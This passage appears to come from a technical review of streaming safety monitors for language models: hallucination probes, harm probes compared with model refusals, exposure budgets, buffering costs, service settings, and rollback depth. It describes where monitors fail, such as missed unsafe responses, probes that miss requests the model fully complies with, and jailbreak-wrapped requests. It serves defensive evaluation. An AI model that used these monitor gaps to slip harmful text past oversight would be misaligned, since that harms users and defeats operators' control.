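The onset of a factual error is easier to locate than the onset of harmful advice. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag names, dates, citations and similar items that a model had invented. They had models write long, detailed answers, used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check each item, and labeled every token of an unsupported item as hallucinated.

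This labelling is too broad when only part of an item is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". Obeso and colleagues therefore added a second loss term that depends only on the highest score within each item, and gradually shifted all the weight to it. Under this term, an invented item needs a high score on only one token, while a supported item should have no high scores.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best measure of the model's uncertainty, even though that measure required several sampled answers. A version of the probe that also trains LoRA adapters (small additions to the model's layers) reached 0.90. In Itkin's experiments, better token scores shortened the delay more than accumulating scores did, so these probes would be a promising input for a CUSUM monitor.

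Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for products, and the false alarm rates support this view. With a threshold that flags 10% of the supported items, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented ones and the LoRA version caught 72%. At that threshold, a monitor would interrupt 65% of answers containing ten correct names and dates, if false alarms are independent. Labeling errors also limit what these scores can show. In a test with planted errors, the annotation pipeline found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

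The evaluation gives each item its highest token score, so it shows that the probe detects an invention by the time the model has finished writing it. The evaluation does not report how many tokens before that point the score rises, but some indirect evidence suggests that it does not rise long before. Ashok and May could not predict from the prompt whether an answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model detected inventions in another model's text almost as well, with AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probed model had not planned that text, so the probes seem to rely mostly on recognising doubtful claims as they appear.

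### Compared with the model's own refusals

Models already refuse many harmful requests without extra computation, so a probe that reads the request should be compared with the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) made this comparison at the same false alarm rate.

Mishra and colleagues used 15 open models from four developers and 2,248 requests whose wording was misleading about whether they were harmful. The 1,712 harmful requests used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers. The 536 harmless ones used either the same wrappers or alarming words, as in a request for synonyms that the user can "murder" in an essay. For each model, they counted how many harmless requests it refused, and set every monitor's threshold to flag the same number of harmless requests.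 The median model refused 4.5% of them, or about 24.

They tested 38 combinations of probe type, training data and reading position. One position was the last token of the user's instruction. The other was the last formatting token before the reply, where the model is about to choose its first word. Their main subject was Latent Guard, an existing monitor that compares a hidden state with the averages for harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. The table gives medians over the 15 models:

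| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the instruction | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of the instruction | 32% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings, text only | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, text only | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

At the end of the instruction, then, the linear probe did no better than a text classifier trained on the same examples, and no better than the refusals. Just before the reply, Latent Guard beat the refusals in 12 models and lost in none, with a median gain of 7 percentage points. (The gap between the two medians in the table is larger because they come from different models.)

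Mishra and colleagues argue that this gain comes from reading the model's decision rather than judging the request. To test this, they took requests that one model refused and another answered. If the probes' scores depended only on the request, the two models' scores should rank these requests the same way, and a statistic that compares the rankings should be 0. It was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply, where each model's scores followed that model's behaviour. Of the 38 combinations, all those that clearly beat the refusals were closely tied to the decision in this way.

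A probe that only reads the model's decision to refuse can still flag more harmful requests than the model refuses, because it also detects near-refusals. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained certain phrases. In an audit of 135 harmful requests that counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Much of the 7-point gain therefore comes from catching near-refusals that the phrase list missed. Such a probe is of little use when the model has fully decided to comply, which is when an operator needs it most.

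*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found the same weakness with a different method. On indirectly worded harmful requests, a linear probe with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts caught 67% of the requests that Gemma 4 31B refused but only 21% of those it answered. Text monitors had the same problem. Llama Guard 3, for example, caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones.

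Harmful requests surrounded by a persuasive argument were an exception. The models refused only 5% of them, while some probes at the end of the instruction caught up to 26%. The thresholds depend on about two dozen harmless requests per model, so small differences between detectors mean little.

Both reading positions come before the first word of the response. The study by Mishra and colleagues therefore covers recognising requests and predicting harm from the prompt, but does not test any probe during the response. Kelp, AERIC and the entity probes read later states, which also contain what the model has written so far. A fair comparison for these probes is a text monitor trained on the same data. The closest comparison on accuracy is between Kelp and fine-tuned text monitors, which Kelp beat by a few points. The probe SingProbe had no timing advantage over the smallest Qwen3Guard monitor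 when Zibakhsh and colleagues limited false alarms to 5%.

### Access and retraining

Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states. A developer who uses a commercial model over the internet receives only text, so the provider would have to run the probe. The developer could instead pass the text through a second, open model and probe that, much as Fang and colleagues read the states of a separate guard model. The transfer results show that this works for invented entities, but it brings back the extra computation of a second model and gives no access to any plans encoded in the first model's hidden states.

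Each probe also works only with the layer and model it was trained on. The numbers in another model's hidden states have different meanings, and often there are more or fewer of them, so the old weights are useless. Training new weights is quick, and Kelp took about an hour on 9,000 responses with Qwen3-8B. Labelling the responses takes more work, but operators can partly reuse them. Kelp on Qwen3-8B did almost as well when trained on responses from the related Qwen3-14B, but noticeably worse with responses from Llama 3.1 8B. An operator who updates the model should at least recheck the threshold, since even a small shift in the scores changes the false alarm rate.

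Another drawback of LoRA probes is that the adapters change the model's hidden states and therefore the text it writes. Obeso and colleagues kept this effect close to zero by penalizing changes to the output probabilities, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even so, the operator has to test a slightly different model as well as a new monitor.

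## How much text the user sees before the system acts

The number of undesired tokens the user sees can differ from the detection delay. With a delay of 12 tokens, the user may see several times that many if the system rarely runs its monitor, but sees none if the system holds back enough text.

### The exposure budget

Suppose a monitor needs to read *d* tokens past the onset before its score is high enough for an alarm. If it runs only every *k* tokens, the alarm also has to wait for the next check, which adds a wait *w* of 0 to *k* − 1 tokens. The verdict lag adds another *v* tokens, and the buffer hides the last *b*:

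exposed tokens ≈ max(0, *d* + *w* + *v* − *b*)

When the sum is positive, the exact count is one higher, because the onset token is also undesired. In the bathroom example, the delay of 8 already included the wait for the check, so the count was 8 + 2 − 6 + 1 = 5.

Suppose a monitor has a detection delay of 12 tokens, a check every 20 tokens and a verdict lag of 4 tokens. The onset can fall anywhere between two checks, so the wait for the next check averages 9.5 tokens. Without a buffer, the user sees an average of 12 + 9.5 + 4 = 25.5 undesired tokens, more than twice the detection delay. With a buffer of 20 tokens, using the average wait in the formula gives 5.5 exposed tokens. The true average is 6.0, because exposure can't fall below zero, so responses with short waits don't fully offset those with long waits. A buffer of 40 tokens hides all the undesired text, since the longest wait gives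 12 + 19 + 4 = 35 tokens.

The operator can also check more often. Checking every 4 tokens instead of every 20 reduces the worst case from 35 tokens to 19, so a buffer of 20 is enough. This shortens the user's wait, but the monitor runs five times as often and uses more computing. A debounce rule that requires two high scores in a row also adds less delay, 4 tokens instead of 20.

So far, the delay has been the same for every response. The table keeps the check every 20 tokens and the lag of 4, but varies the delays:

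| Detection delays | No buffer | Buffer of 20 | Buffer of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 tokens | 25.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 4 tokens in 90% of responses, 84 in the rest | 25.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 12 tokens in 95% of responses, the rest missed | 39.2 | 20.7 | 15.0 |

The first two rows have the same mean delay. In the second, a 40-token buffer hides all the undesired text in nine out of ten responses. In the remaining tenth, the user sees an average of 57.5 undesired tokens, which is enough for a set of instructions. Hiding those as well would take a 107-token buffer, and every user would have to wait for it to fill.

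The third row assumes that the monitor misses 5% of undesired responses and that each missed response has 300 undesired tokens. The user sees all of these tokens whatever the buffer size, so the misses alone add 15 tokens to the average. A 5% miss rate is realistic, since the larger StreamGuard missed 4.9% of unsafe responses in the test by Kavumba and colleagues. To choose a buffer size, an operator therefore needs the miss rate and a high percentile of the delay for caught responses, such as the 95th. Most published results give only the mean or median delay.

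### What a buffer costs

Buffering delays the first visible word by the time the model takes to fill the buffer. On Nvidia H100 chips, Kavumba and colleagues measured 9.8 milliseconds per token for Llama 3 8B and 99.2 milliseconds for the 70B version. At those speeds, a 40-token buffer delays the first word by about 0.4 seconds with the 8B model and 4 seconds with the 70B model. They used a simple software setup and expect production systems to be faster.

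After that, the text appears at the model's normal speed, 40 tokens behind. If the monitor is slower than the model, the text appears at the monitor's speed instead.

The user waits a second time when the monitor raises an alarm. If the system deletes the 40 withheld tokens and has the model rewrite them, the display stops until the monitor has passed the replacements. That takes at least another 0.4 or 4 seconds, even if the alarm was false.

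Some systems instead hold each chunk until the monitor has checked it. The user then sees none of the chunk during the wait for the check or the verdict lag, but the detection delay can still expose harmful text. If that text starts near the end of a chunk, the monitor may pass the chunk because it has not yet processed enough of the harmful text to flag it.

With a delay of 12 tokens and chunks of 20, the onset and the token that triggers the alarm fall in the same chunk 40% of the time, and the user sees nothing undesired. Otherwise the user sees between 1 and 12 undesired tokens. The average over all cases is 3.9. Chunks of 200 tokens would reduce the average to 0.4, but with the 70-billion-parameter model the user would wait almost 20 seconds for the first word.

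### Checking one sentence while the model writes the next

*SentGuard* describes a chunked system that hides most of the verdict lag. The system uses punctuation to group tokens into sentences. After each sentence, a 4-billion-parameter monitor judges the request and the response up to the end of that sentence while the model writes the next one. The system shows the completed sentence only if the monitor passes it. In the choir example, the user would see "Maria left the choir in May" while the model writes the sentence with the address. The monitor would judge that second sentence as a whole before the user sees any of it.

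The developers estimated the added delay by replaying test responses as simulated streams. The average response had 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks. Each chunk had about 10 tokens, which is short for a sentence, and took 36 milliseconds to check. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to the response. If the model keeps writing during the checks, the delay is only 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens per second, because only the last check runs after the writing is finished. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes each chunk faster than the monitor can check it, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

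These figures describe when the response finishes. The user sees the first sentence only after the model has written the whole sentence and the monitor has passed it. At 20 tokens per second, a 10-token sentence takes more than half a second to appear.

As noted earlier, the monitor flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and 7.41% of safe responses at some point, across five test sets. Detection within two sentences ranged from 83.5% on BeaverTails to 98.3% on Safe-RLHF, where the monitor also flagged 15.2% of safe responses.

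The comparison with Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming monitor is more informative on WildGuardTest, where the two monitors had similar false alarm rates (4.5% of safe responses for SentGuard's and 4.0% for Qwen3Guard's). SentGuard's monitor flagged 88.7% of unsafe responses within two sentences, while Qwen3Guard's flagged 52.8%. These early alarms probably don't come from judging the request alone, which would cause far more false alarms on this test set.

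Training on partial responses seems to account for much of the monitor's speed. On WildGuardTest, a version trained only on complete responses flagged 61.3% of unsafe responses within two sentences, 27 percentage points less than the version trained on partial responses. The paper doesn't report the false alarm rate for the version trained only on complete responses, so part of the gain could come from a greater tendency to flag any response, safe or unsafe.

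None of these results directly measures how much text the user sees before the system acts. If the monitor fires on the second sentence, the user has already read the first, which might be a harmless introduction or the first step of the instructions.

### How much computing a monitor needs

The verdict lag depends on how fast the monitor runs compared with the model. Kavumba and colleagues define ρ as the monitor's time per decision divided by the model's time per token. They estimate that max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1) extra tokens reach the user while the monitor decides, where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up. If ρ is below 1, the verdict on each token arrives before the next token is ready.

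Developers have measured costs under quite different conditions:

| Monitor | Cost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 0.3 to 8 billion parameters | 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision | One H100; average over 1,024 tokens, after a first 1,024 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8 billion | 22.2 ms per step for one response, 23.7 ms for 64 at once | One H100; 512 tokens of instructions and prompt |
| AERIC, a probe | Responses take 2.34% longer | One RTX 6000 Ada; Qwen3-8B; 63 harmful prompts; at most 64 answer tokens |
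| Qwen3Guard streaming monitor, 4 billion | Responses take 79.40% longer | Same as AERIC |

All the StreamGuard versions have a ratio below 1 with both Llama models. The highest is 0.969, for the largest version monitoring Llama 3 8B. The ratios are averages, so with one this close to 1, some verdicts would probably arrive a token late.

Lenin and colleagues also give HaloGuard's processing time as 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream, which is 23.7 milliseconds divided by 64 responses. Operators can use this figure to estimate how many chips they need, but the lag for each of the 64 responses is still the full 23.7 milliseconds.

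With Llama 3 70B, HaloGuard would easily keep up. With the 8B model, its ratio is about 2.3, and the formula gives two extra tokens. That estimate is too low if the monitor scores one token per step, because the lag then grows as the model writes. By the time the model has written 500 tokens, the monitor would have scored about 220. The lag stays at a few tokens only if the monitor processes all the waiting tokens together in one step. HaloGuard could also be made faster, because most of the 22.2 milliseconds is spent launching operations on the chip, and Lenin and colleagues did not apply a standard technique for reducing this overhead.

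The large gap between AERIC and Qwen3Guard comes from a test in which the language model and the monitor shared one chip. The times in *AERIC* include the work of both, and generation continued after an alarm, so early stopping saved no time. If the two took turns on the chip, an overhead of 79.40% means that the ratio of monitor time to model time was about 0.8. On its own chip, the Qwen3Guard monitor could then keep up with the model, and the user might notice almost no delay. The operator would still have to pay for the second chip, so the probe's main advantage is that it costs less to run.

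Ordinary moderation classifiers slow responses even more. In the same test, responses took 159% longer with ShieldGemma and 217% longer with WildGuard, even though each classifier ran only once every 8 tokens.

### What deployed services release before checking

Several commercial services, including Amazon's, let developers choose between checking text first and showing it first. Microsoft's Azure cloud checks text from OpenAI models first by default and calls the option to show it first the Asynchronous Filter, according to Microsoft's guide *Content streaming*.

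In asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating content, or roughly 250 tokens at four characters per token. The bathroom answer has about 320 characters, so all of it, including the mention of bleach and vinegar, could be on the screen before the signal arrives. Microsoft recommends this mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing, and only where the application can remove text it has already shown.

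Some developers apparently choose the Asynchronous Filter for speed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a software library, covers the complaint that Azure's text arrives slowly and in big chunks. It gives a solution reported by users, which is to switch to this filter. Switching makes the text flow smoothly but also removes the check before release.

Developers can set the chunk size in NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's software for adding checks to language models. Nvidia's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as hallucination detection, and 128 tokens for a faster response. A second setting, 50 by default, controls how many earlier tokens the check can read with each new chunk. If a response defines a code word at token 20 and uses it at token 260, a check of tokens 201 to 400 would not include the definition.

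The guide's sample configuration uses chunks of 200 tokens and turns on `stream_first`, which sends tokens to the user while the software is still collecting them for the check. The average wait for a check is 99.5 tokens. With the delay of 12 and the lag of 4 from the earlier example, the user would see about 115 undesired tokens, far more of them due to the check interval than to the monitor's own delay.

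For agents on Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default check interval of 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, and notes that a longer interval means larger chunks and fewer checks. Bedrock can mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, but AWS does not support this in asynchronous mode, where the user may already have the number by the time the scan finds it.

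After a detection, these services stop sending text and leave the developer's application to handle what happens next. NVIDIA sends an error message and warns that the objectionable text may already have reached the user. Anthropic marks the response as a refusal but delivers it with the status code for success, so an application that checks only for errors would leave a partial answer on the screen without explanation.

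Messages in Azure's asynchronous mode indicate how far the filter has checked the text, so a developer could buffer output selectively. For example, the application might show ordinary prose immediately but hold back code until the filter has passed it.

### Text that nobody can withdraw

Rollback removes tokens from the model's input on the server, but the copy on the user's device stays until the application deletes it. A web page can do that, but an application can't take back text it has already spoken aloud or sent by SMS.

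Even on a web page, deleting text works only if the user hasn't read it yet. The system often has a little time to do this because models generate text faster than people read. At 99.2 milliseconds per token, Llama 3 70B generates seven or eight words per second, while most adults read about four. When the alarm fires, the user has therefore read fewer tokens than were exposed. But text that suddenly disappears attracts attention, and anyone who wants harmful instructions can record the stream and read it later.

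Programs can act on text as soon as they receive it, which leaves no margin for a late alarm. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant to cancel one item, and the model writes a command that cancels the entire order. The command ends at token 40, and the shop's software executes it. The alarm comes at token 46, and the system rolls back to token 25. The order is still cancelled, but the command is no longer in the model's input, so the model may tell the customer that the other items will arrive on Friday. To repair this, the system has to restore the order with a separate command and add a note to the model's input about what happened.

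It is easier to check the command before the software executes it. The software usually needs the complete command anyway, so the check adds only the time for one verdict, about 22 milliseconds with a monitor as fast as HaloGuard. The monitor also has to judge commands, which is a different task from judging prose. Lenin and colleagues exclude tool calls and actions from HaloGuard's scope unless they appear as text in the response. In the shop example, "cancel order" looks harmless unless the monitor also reads what the customer asked for.

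## How far back to roll

After an alarm, the system rolls back by deleting the most recent tokens. The best number to delete depends on how long after the error the alarm came and on how strongly the remaining text leads the model to repeat the error.

### Covering the delay

The rollback has to remove everything from the onset to the newest token:

rollback depth ≥ detection delay + wait for the check + verdict lag + 1

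Delay here means the delay a monitor would have if it ran after every token. Because delays vary, an operator has to choose how long a delay to cover. Suppose a monitor has a 1-in-12 chance of firing at each token after the onset. Its delays then follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 12 tokens. A rollback depth that allows for a delay of 12 tokens falls short in about 35% of rollbacks. Allowing for 35 tokens reduces that to 5%, and allowing for 53 reduces it to 1%. With a check every 20 tokens and a verdict lag of 4, covering a 35-token delay takes a depth of up to 35 + 19 + 4 + 1 = 59 tokens, where the 1 is the onset token.

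If a rollback doesn't go back far enough to remove the start of an error, the monitor may fire again, and the system can then go back further. But the monitor may not fire a second time. For example, the uncertainty signals that Snel and Oh studied are weak after the first token of an invented claim, so a monitor that relies on them has little left to detect if that token stays in the text.

### Text that leads back to the error

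Deleting all the undesired text isn't always enough, because the text before it may already commit the model to the same mistake. Say a cyclist rides 15 km at 10 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h, and a user asks for the average speed and the total time. The model answers, with each word or number counting as one token:

> The cyclist rides out at 10 km/h and back at 30. For the average speed, add the two speeds and halve the sum. The average is 20 km/h. At that speed, the 30 km round trip takes 90 minutes.

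The correct answers are 15 km/h and two hours, because the cyclist spends three times as long on the slow half. If we define the onset as the first wrong number, it is token 27, "20". Rolling back to that point leaves "add the two speeds and halve the sum. The average is" in the input, so the model will almost certainly write 20 again.

Let *d* now stand for the rollback depth, and let *s*(*d*) be the chance that one regeneration from that depth avoids the error. *ExTra* (2026) uses the standard result that independent attempts, each with a success chance of *p*, take 1/*p* tries on average. If each attempt writes about *d* tokens, the expected cost is *d* / *s*(*d*). With invented values:

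| Depth *d* | Chance of success *s*(*d*) | Expected tokens | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 27% |
| 40 | 0.6 | 67 | 94% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 250 | 99% |

Rolling back further saves tokens only while the chance of success grows by a larger factor than the depth. Going from 10 to 40 tokens saves tokens because the depth grows fourfold and the chance sixfold, but going from 40 to 200 does not, because the depth grows fivefold and the chance by only a third. The formula assumes that attempts differ from each other because the system samples at random or changes something each time. It also leaves out false alarms, each of which deletes *d* tokens of good text.

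### What resampling shows

Researchers can estimate *s*(*d*) by cutting a response at many points and having the model continue from each one several times. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled responses this way and used change-point detection to find tokens where the distribution of final answers shifts abruptly.

In mathematics, a model is usually less likely to recover when more of a wrong solution stays in place. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), Kim, Shrestha and colleagues collected rare wrong solutions to problems that a small model solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts. They kept between 10% and 90% of each wrong solution, in steps of 10 points, and had the model continue. Accuracy was close to 100% from the bare question and tended towards zero as the kept part grew. The decline was not always steady,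 so a deeper rollback can occasionally do worse than a shallower one. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), even short flawed openings left a 14-billion-parameter model with an accuracy gap of about 20 points on a set of competition problems.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, compared restart points directly. They call an early wrong assumption that later checking fails to undo a *thinking trap*, and they trained a small model to predict the paragraph where it begins. The table shows how often three models reached the correct answer after a restart:

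| Restart point | 4B model | 8B model | 20B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the trap | 13.9% | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Later, where the model was rechecking its work | 9.5% | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| Random | 4.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |

For the 20-billion-parameter model, restarting before the trap uses fewer tokens overall unless each attempt takes more than 2.6 times as many tokens as restarting at the later point. It might well take more, because 44% of traps lay in the first fifth of the reasoning. Choosing a better restart point also solves only part of the problem, since over 80% of attempts failed even from the best of these points.

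For one coding agent, the chance of success often fell well before anything visibly went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied 47 of its failed runs. They restored the state after many of the agent's steps, such as reading a file or running a test, and let the agent continue at least eight times from each. In one run, the success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at the sixth step, when a file search led the agent towards the wrong part of the program. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in success rate came no later than the agent's first edit, so no test of its edits could have failed yet.

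The runs also show why the labelled onset can be a poor guide to rollback depth. Shen and colleagues had four language models mark the first mistake in each transcript, then measured the success rate just before and after 95 of the marked steps. The success rate did not drop at 64 of them. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for at least half of the drop in success rate, so there was no single correct step to return to.

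### Rules for choosing the point

A live system can't afford to measure *s*(*d*) for each response. The curves for the coding agent took 331 continuations per run. Systems therefore use simpler rules:

- **Fixed depth.** The system always deletes the same number of tokens. Hu and colleagues delete the whole buffer, so the depth equals the buffer length.
- **Boundary.** The system goes back to the start of the current sentence, or of the current statement in a program, so that the model doesn't resume in the middle of a thought.
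- **Last reset plus a margin.** A CUSUM total stays near zero on clean text, so the last point where it was zero is an estimate of the onset. The margin allows for error in that estimate.
- **Uncertainty.** The system returns to the token where the model was least sure what to write next, or to the sharpest rise in uncertainty before that peak.
- **Reported error line.** When a program fails to run, the error message usually includes a line number.
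- **Start of the response.** The system discards everything.

A model can also name the point to return to, as in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), but that takes special training.

To compare the rules on the cyclist's answer, suppose the alarm comes at token 38 ("90") and the system acts immediately. The CUSUM total was last zero at token 26, and the margin is 12 tokens. The model's uncertainty jumped at "add" and peaked two tokens later, at "two".

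| Rule | Depth | Kept text ends in | Wrong method still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the sentence | 10 | "20 km/h." | yes, with the wrong result |
| Fixed depth of 12 | 12 | "The average is" | yes |
| Uncertainty peak | 21 | "add the" | partly |
| Rise before the peak | 23 | "For the average speed," | no |
| Last reset plus margin | 24 | "For the average" | no |
| Start of the response | 38 | nothing | no |

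The fixed depth exactly meets the coverage condition but still fails. If a checker flagged only "90 minutes" as wrong, an error line would do no better than the sentence rule, because the cause lies two sentences earlier.

Starting over always removes the cause, but it also discards whatever was right. For the coding agent, Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the right moment would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming that a monitor never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. When they restarted 30 failed runs eight times each, 39% of the restarts succeeded, compared with 26% when the agent continued. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) tests a compromise in which the agent starts over but keeps some of its edits. This uses more tokens than a plain restart because the interrupted agent has to keep working until it has made the edits.

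### An estimated point against a fixed depth

MGT-B, the controller in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, rolls back to the last reset of its running total, plus a margin of 64 tokens. Every 32 tokens, it scores the latest 64 tokens for uncertainty, repetition and sudden changes in uncertainty, and adds the result to that total. After a rollback, the model continues with less randomness, a penalty on repeated words and a block on the phrases it had been repeating.

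The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 500 problems of MATH-500. One run compared several variants:

| Method | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 276 | 55.2% |
| MGT-B, estimated restart point | 281 | 56.2% |
| Same alarms, fixed depth of 1,024 tokens | 284 | 56.8% |
| Same alarms, rollback with no other change | 270 | 54.0% |

Estimating the restart point gave no measurable advantage over a fixed depth, since a difference of three problems is well within chance. One likely reason is that both rules delete similar amounts of text. Over three runs, MGT-B deleted 317,312 tokens from 339 responses, or about 940 per response, though some responses had more than one rollback. Rollback alone did no better than ordinary generation, so any benefit depends on what the system changes before regenerating the text.

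Across those three runs, MGT-B raised accuracy from 54.73% to 56.40%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.47 to 2.80 points, so the effect is probably real but small. The gain disappeared on Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems, where accuracy was 16.60% with MGT-B and 16.67% without it. MGT-B intervened in only 4.6% of responses on Omni-MATH, compared with 22.6% on MATH-500.

Neither dataset labels where errors begin, so it isn't possible to calculate the delays or check whether the rollbacks reached the errors. But the decision rule implies that alarms come late. Even if every 64-token window scored higher than 99% of comparable reference windows, it would take seven windows for the total to reach the MATH-500 threshold, and seven overlapping windows span 256 tokens. A short rollback would return the model to the middle of the passage that triggered the alarm.

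### Going back one token

*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* reports the opposite result, that rolling back one token works best. Its monitor compares the direction of the hidden state at layer 16 with its direction at the previous token. If the direction reverses sharply while the model is uncertain, the system deletes the newest token, adds a correction vector to the hidden state and generates a replacement. In one example, the model was factoring *x*² − 5*x* + 6 and wrote (*x* + 3) instead of (*x* − 3), a mistake that replacing one token can fix.

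With Llama 3 8B, on 100 problems set aside for tuning, accuracy changed with depth as follows:

| Rollback depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8% |
| 1 | 44.3% |
| 2 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 39.1% |

The change in score from depth 0 to depth 1 probably doesn't measure the effect of rollback. The depth 0 score is identical to the model's ordinary score on the main 500-problem test, so it seems to come from running the model without the method, which would mean without the correction vector too. The decline from depth 1 to depth 3 is more informative, but it is small for a test of 100 problems. The paper also doesn't explain why its scores have decimals, since a single run on 100 problems can produce only whole percentages.

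If the decline is real, the correction vectors may explain it. The developers computed them from the hidden states at the token where the direction reversed. The hidden states are different two or three tokens earlier, so the same vectors may not fit them.

The main result, a rise from 28.8% to 44.0% on the 500 test problems, also needs some caution because the system used about 750 tokens per problem, while an ordinary answer used about 255. The system rolled back only 1.61 times per problem on average, by one token each time, so rollbacks account for about two of the roughly 500 extra tokens. The rest must come from much longer answers, and longer working can improve accuracy in mathematics without any rollback.

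The paper also tested which layer to monitor. Layer 14 separated correct from incorrect answers better than layer 16 did (AUROC 0.718 versus 0.652), but using layer 14 gave an accuracy of only 29.2%, almost the same as without the method. The correction vectors came from layer 16, which put layer 14 at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't show that layer 14 is a bad place for corrections in general. Still, a better detector can make the whole system worse, so an operator should choose a monitor by the quality of the text after rollback and not just by detection scores.

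### The rise before the peak

*REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of restart points, because it changes only the restart point. The method has no alarm. It builds the response in up to 16 blocks, and in each block it regenerates ten times from random points, then once from a point chosen by uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. A score based on the model's own probabilities determines whether each new version replaces the old one.

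To choose the point, REWIND finds the token with the highest entropy, looks up to five tokens back for the largest increase from one token to the next, and then moves to just after the nearest punctuation mark in the ten tokens before that. Ding and colleagues tested alternatives with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| Extra regeneration in each block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.60% |
| From a random punctuation mark | 73.20% |
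| From the entropy peak | 74.20% |
| From a random point just before the peak | 75.20% |
| From the largest rise before the peak | 77.60% |

The last three points lie within about 15 tokens of each other but, surprisingly, differ by up to 3.4 points in accuracy. The cyclist's answer suggests a possible reason. A cut at the peak can leave in place the first words of a bad decision, which a cut a few tokens earlier would remove. This would also explain why a random point before the peak did slightly better than the peak.

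The 2.4-point lead over cutting at a random nearby position is less certain, because accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for REWIND and 2.0 for random cuts alone. The advantage of the rise over the peak is better supported. Ding and colleagues repeated that comparison with six configurations of different signals, and the rise did better every time, by 0.2 to 3.4 points.

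Extending the search window back as far as 20 tokens lowered accuracy to 73.60%. A wider window contains more increases in entropy, and the largest one may be unrelated to the error.

MATH-500 doesn't mark the first error in a response, so these results show which rollback points are useful, but not whether they match the first error. In about two thirds of the remaining failures, REWIND detected a spike in uncertainty, but the regenerated text was still wrong. The other third were confident errors that produced no spike.

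### When a program fails to run

Code has an advantage over prose because the system can run it. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, the system runs a syntax check and the task's example tests after each new line. When a check fails, it rolls back to the reported error line. If the same location fails more than twice in a row, it rolls back to the most uncertain statement instead.

One experiment gave three strategies the same limit of 1,536 generated tokens per task, using CodeLlama-7B on the 164 tasks of HumanEval:

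| Strategy | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from scratch | 23.17% | 1,224 | none |
| Reported error line only | 32.32% | 935 | 72 |
| Error line, then most uncertain statement | 41.46% | 644 | 13 |

When the system used only the error line to decide how far to roll back, it used 935 tokens and 72 rollbacks per task, so each rollback deleted at most 13 tokens on average. It kept returning to the line where the failure appeared, but the cause was probably further up. With the uncertainty rule, the system needed far fewer rollbacks, and each deleted at most 48 tokens on average.

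However, uncertainty alone worked less well than the error line. In a separate comparison on HumanEval, ordinary generation solved 23% of tasks, rollback guided only by uncertainty 27%, rollback guided by error messages 33%, and the combination 39%. The paper reports single runs, so small differences are weak evidence, but the combination solved 15 more tasks than the error line alone in the same-budget test. On CodeForces2305, a set of 90 much harder problems, the combination solved four and each of the other strategies solved two.

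The paper's examples also show why one rollback depth can't suit every error. In one program, the model had stored an average under the name `mean` and then tried to call `mean` as a function. Deleting a few characters repairs that line. In another, the model was listing possible inputs one by one, each with its own answer, instead of writing a general method. The repair replaced the whole block with a loop.

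### Why the best depths differ

The best depths in these experiments range from a single token to about a thousand:

| System | Depth | What triggers a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Phase-Shift Rollback | 1 token | a sudden change at the newest token |
| Code rollback with uncertainty | at most 48 tokens on average | a failed check after a line |
| MGT-B | about 940 tokens per affected response | a long stretch of repetitive or uncertain text |

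Much of this range follows from the coverage condition. A monitor that reacts to the newest token needs to delete very little if that token is the error, while one that accumulates evidence over hundreds of tokens has to go back at least that far. The depth also depends on the kind of error, since correcting a wrong sign takes one new token, but correcting a wrong method requires going back to where the model chose it. Response length limits the depth too, because a rollback of 1,024 tokens would erase most short answers. MGT-B worked on responses of more than 4,000 tokens.

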